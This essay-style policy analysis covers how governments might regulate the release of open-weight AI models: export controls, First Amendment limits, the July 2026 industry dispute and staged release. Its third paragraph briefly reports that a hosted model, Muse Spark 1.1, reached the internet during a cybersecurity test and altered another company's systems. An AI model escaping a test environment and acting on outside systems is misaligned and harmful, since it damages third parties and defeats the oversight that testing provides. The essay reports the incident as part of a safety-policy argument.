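The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 come closer to regulating publication. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. It also promises simplified licences for open-source exports. The exemption for public technology protects copies of Kimi K3 that people already have, but it may not cover the first publication of K3's successor, because the successor is not public until then. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. If officials treat uploading new weights as an export, China would have a form of control before release, although it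 might care as much about protecting its technological position as about safety.

The United States set up a voluntary review of advanced models under an executive order of June 2026. MacCarthy writes that little about the review is public and that it is voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate may face export controls. The review appears to exclude open-weight models, which MacCarthy attributes partly to lobbying led by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

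The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. In August Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights should not exempt the new version from the tests given to the hosted model. If anything, the new version needs stricter tests, because Meta can still correct the hosted model but not the copies other people have downloaded.

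California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so its disclosure duties cover open-weight releases by developers of the largest models. It does not require the state to approve a release.

### Whether Americans have a right to publish weights

A US licensing law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order or licence requirement that stops someone from publishing. They usually prefer to let people publish and punish them later if they broke the law. The argument from irreversibility instead supports control before release, because release can't be undone.

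The closest precedent may be a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The order shows that a court may block publication in advance when the feared harm is extreme and irreversible. But it became useless once someone else published, which could easily happen with a model.

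These protections apply fully only if publishing weights is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that requiring an export licence for it was an unlawful prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine.

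Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California safety bill, argues that model weights seldom express anyone's message because no human writes them and hardly anyone can interpret them. On this view, a law that restricts a model because it can help make a biological weapon regulates what the file does, so courts would apply at most intermediate scrutiny. That test requires an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and a rule reasonably limited to that purpose. The appeals court that upheld the order against *2600* over the DVD program used much the same test.

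Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. The government would then face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule. A law against publishing models that can design pandemic viruses might pass this test, but a licensing requirement for all large models probably would not.

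The view that weights are mainly functional seems stronger, because people download Kimi K3 to run it and could learn very little by reading trillions of numbers. But no Supreme Court decision settles the point, so Vagle proposed in October 2026 that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech.

Existing cases suggest what such protections could be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required that film censors decide quickly, that a judge rule promptly and that the government bear the burden of proof. For permits that do not depend on the content of speech, the Court required less in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), mainly clear standards and access to a court. An office that licenses the release of model weights might have to name the dangerous abilities it tests for, decide within 60 days and justify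 any refusal to a judge.

These safeguards would also protect developers from an office that disliked their politics or favoured their competitors. The deadline is the difficult part, because if developers could publish whenever the office missed it, a staff shortage could lead to the irreversible release of a dangerous model. It would be safer to let the office ask a judge for a short extension when early tests were alarming.

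Free speech is only one of the legal obstacles. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open weights. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), for instance, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. An agency that relied on an old export law to require a licence for weights would therefore take a considerable legal risk, and a new law from Congress would be much safer.

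### The dispute of July 2026

The drawbacks of control before release became a matter of public dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In response, Nvidia organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, including OpenAI and Google, which joined late. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

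The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that open weights let universities and small firms use advanced AI cheaply and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. These benefits are real, although many signatories have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models and cloud companies rent them servers.

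The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is compatible with testing before release if a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm. If the harm must already have happened to someone, a regulator could act on a dangerous open-weight model only once it was too late to recall it.

In Anthropic's own statement, published on 27 July, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open weights. He called models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to stop attackers. He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers,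 and wanted tests to settle the question.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, is unconvinced by Anthropic's position. In the rest of his headline, he accuses the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He points out that Anthropic has released no open-weight models. He does not consider distillation theft, and compares learning from another model's answers to reading. He also expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as the Linux operating system did, so he thinks American restrictions would ensure that the world builds on foreign models.

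Masnick's charge is exaggerated but contains an important point. A test that treats open and closed models alike can still restrict open ones much more. If a hosted model shows a dangerous ability, its developer can add filters, monitor customers and launch it anyway. A developer that wants to publish the weights has no equally reliable remedy. Lawfare acknowledged that an openly released model that had failed certification probably could not meet SB 1047's precautions. For such models, Anthropic's proposal could amount to a ban on open release, although not on open weights in general.

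Critics also suspect the motives of companies that sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, object that closer scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. An exemption for less capable models would protect most small developers, but not a small company that built a very capable one, and that company might be the most valuable competitor.

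The economic cost could be large. A Brookings essay calls policies that impede a domestic open-weight industry the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. This strong claim applies better to broad restrictions than to a few months of testing for a handful of models. Hedlin would rather make developing safer American open-weight models a national priority, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones.

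Other countries worry about AI sovereignty, their ability to run AI without depending on foreigners. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines what an end to open releases would mean for that ability. The June order against Fable 5 showed European companies how such dependence can hurt them. If the United States and China both restricted new weights, countries without a leading developer would have to keep using older models or depend on foreign hosts. But the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

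Buytaert tries to limit these drawbacks with a strict test for blocking a release. The danger must be much greater than that from closed models and other tools people can already use, and a block must do more than move access to another country. For other releases, he prefers the way America regulates cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, to the way it approves drugs.

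Buytaert's test would prevent most pointless bans. It would rarely affect a developer that was catching up, since its model would add little to those already public, and it would mainly restrain one whose open model was far ahead. But the comparison with cars is imperfect. American regulators can let carmakers certify their own vehicles partly because they can order a recall if the certificate is wrong, whereas an openly released model can't be recalled. The evidence Buytaert demands would also have to come from tests done before release. Mandatory testing therefore complements a strict standard for blocking releases, and Amodei and Buytaert disagree less than the public argument suggested.

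### Releasing in stages

A regulator has options between immediate publication and a ban. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues favour graduated release, in which a model's abilities determine how openly its developer may share it. In a later essay, they suggest that more advanced models should face stricter conditions, and that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are.

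In practice, a developer might move through four stages:

1. It hosts the model for selected testers and defenders.
2. It hosts the model for the public and watches for misuse.
3. It gives the weights to vetted laboratories and companies.
4. It publishes the weights.

The first two stages are reversible, and they produce the information that makes a delay worthwhile. A regulator could set conditions for moving on, such as a test of the model with its refusals removed or enough time for software companies to fix the flaws the model found. Most models could go straight to the last stage, so the plan is much less restrictive than a ban. It also gives the developer a reason to solve safety problems, since doing so brings publication closer.

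Weights shared only with vetted users can still leak, as LLaMA's did. If each holder has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 holders and 63% with 200. A regulator should treat this stage as nearly irreversible unless the group is very small or can use the weights only on guarded servers.

Better safeguards inside the weights could let developers openly release more models. Researchers are trying to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, or to erase dangerous knowledge from them. Özcan and colleagues want much more investment in both methods, though they accept that critics have found them either easy to circumvent or damaging to useful abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as another promising approach. A developer that could prove such a safeguard withstood determined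 attackers would have a good case for releasing the weights of a model it would otherwise have to keep hosted.

Staged release also depends on how long a rival takes to publish something similar. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the closed models' lead gives time to warn people and prepare. The post is neutral on open weights, partly because any serious danger should become visible in closed models first. CEPS is also hopeful, but points out that early access to Mythos went to very large companies. Smaller organisations gain little from a delay unless they can use the model, or the fixes that others make with it, before the delay ends.
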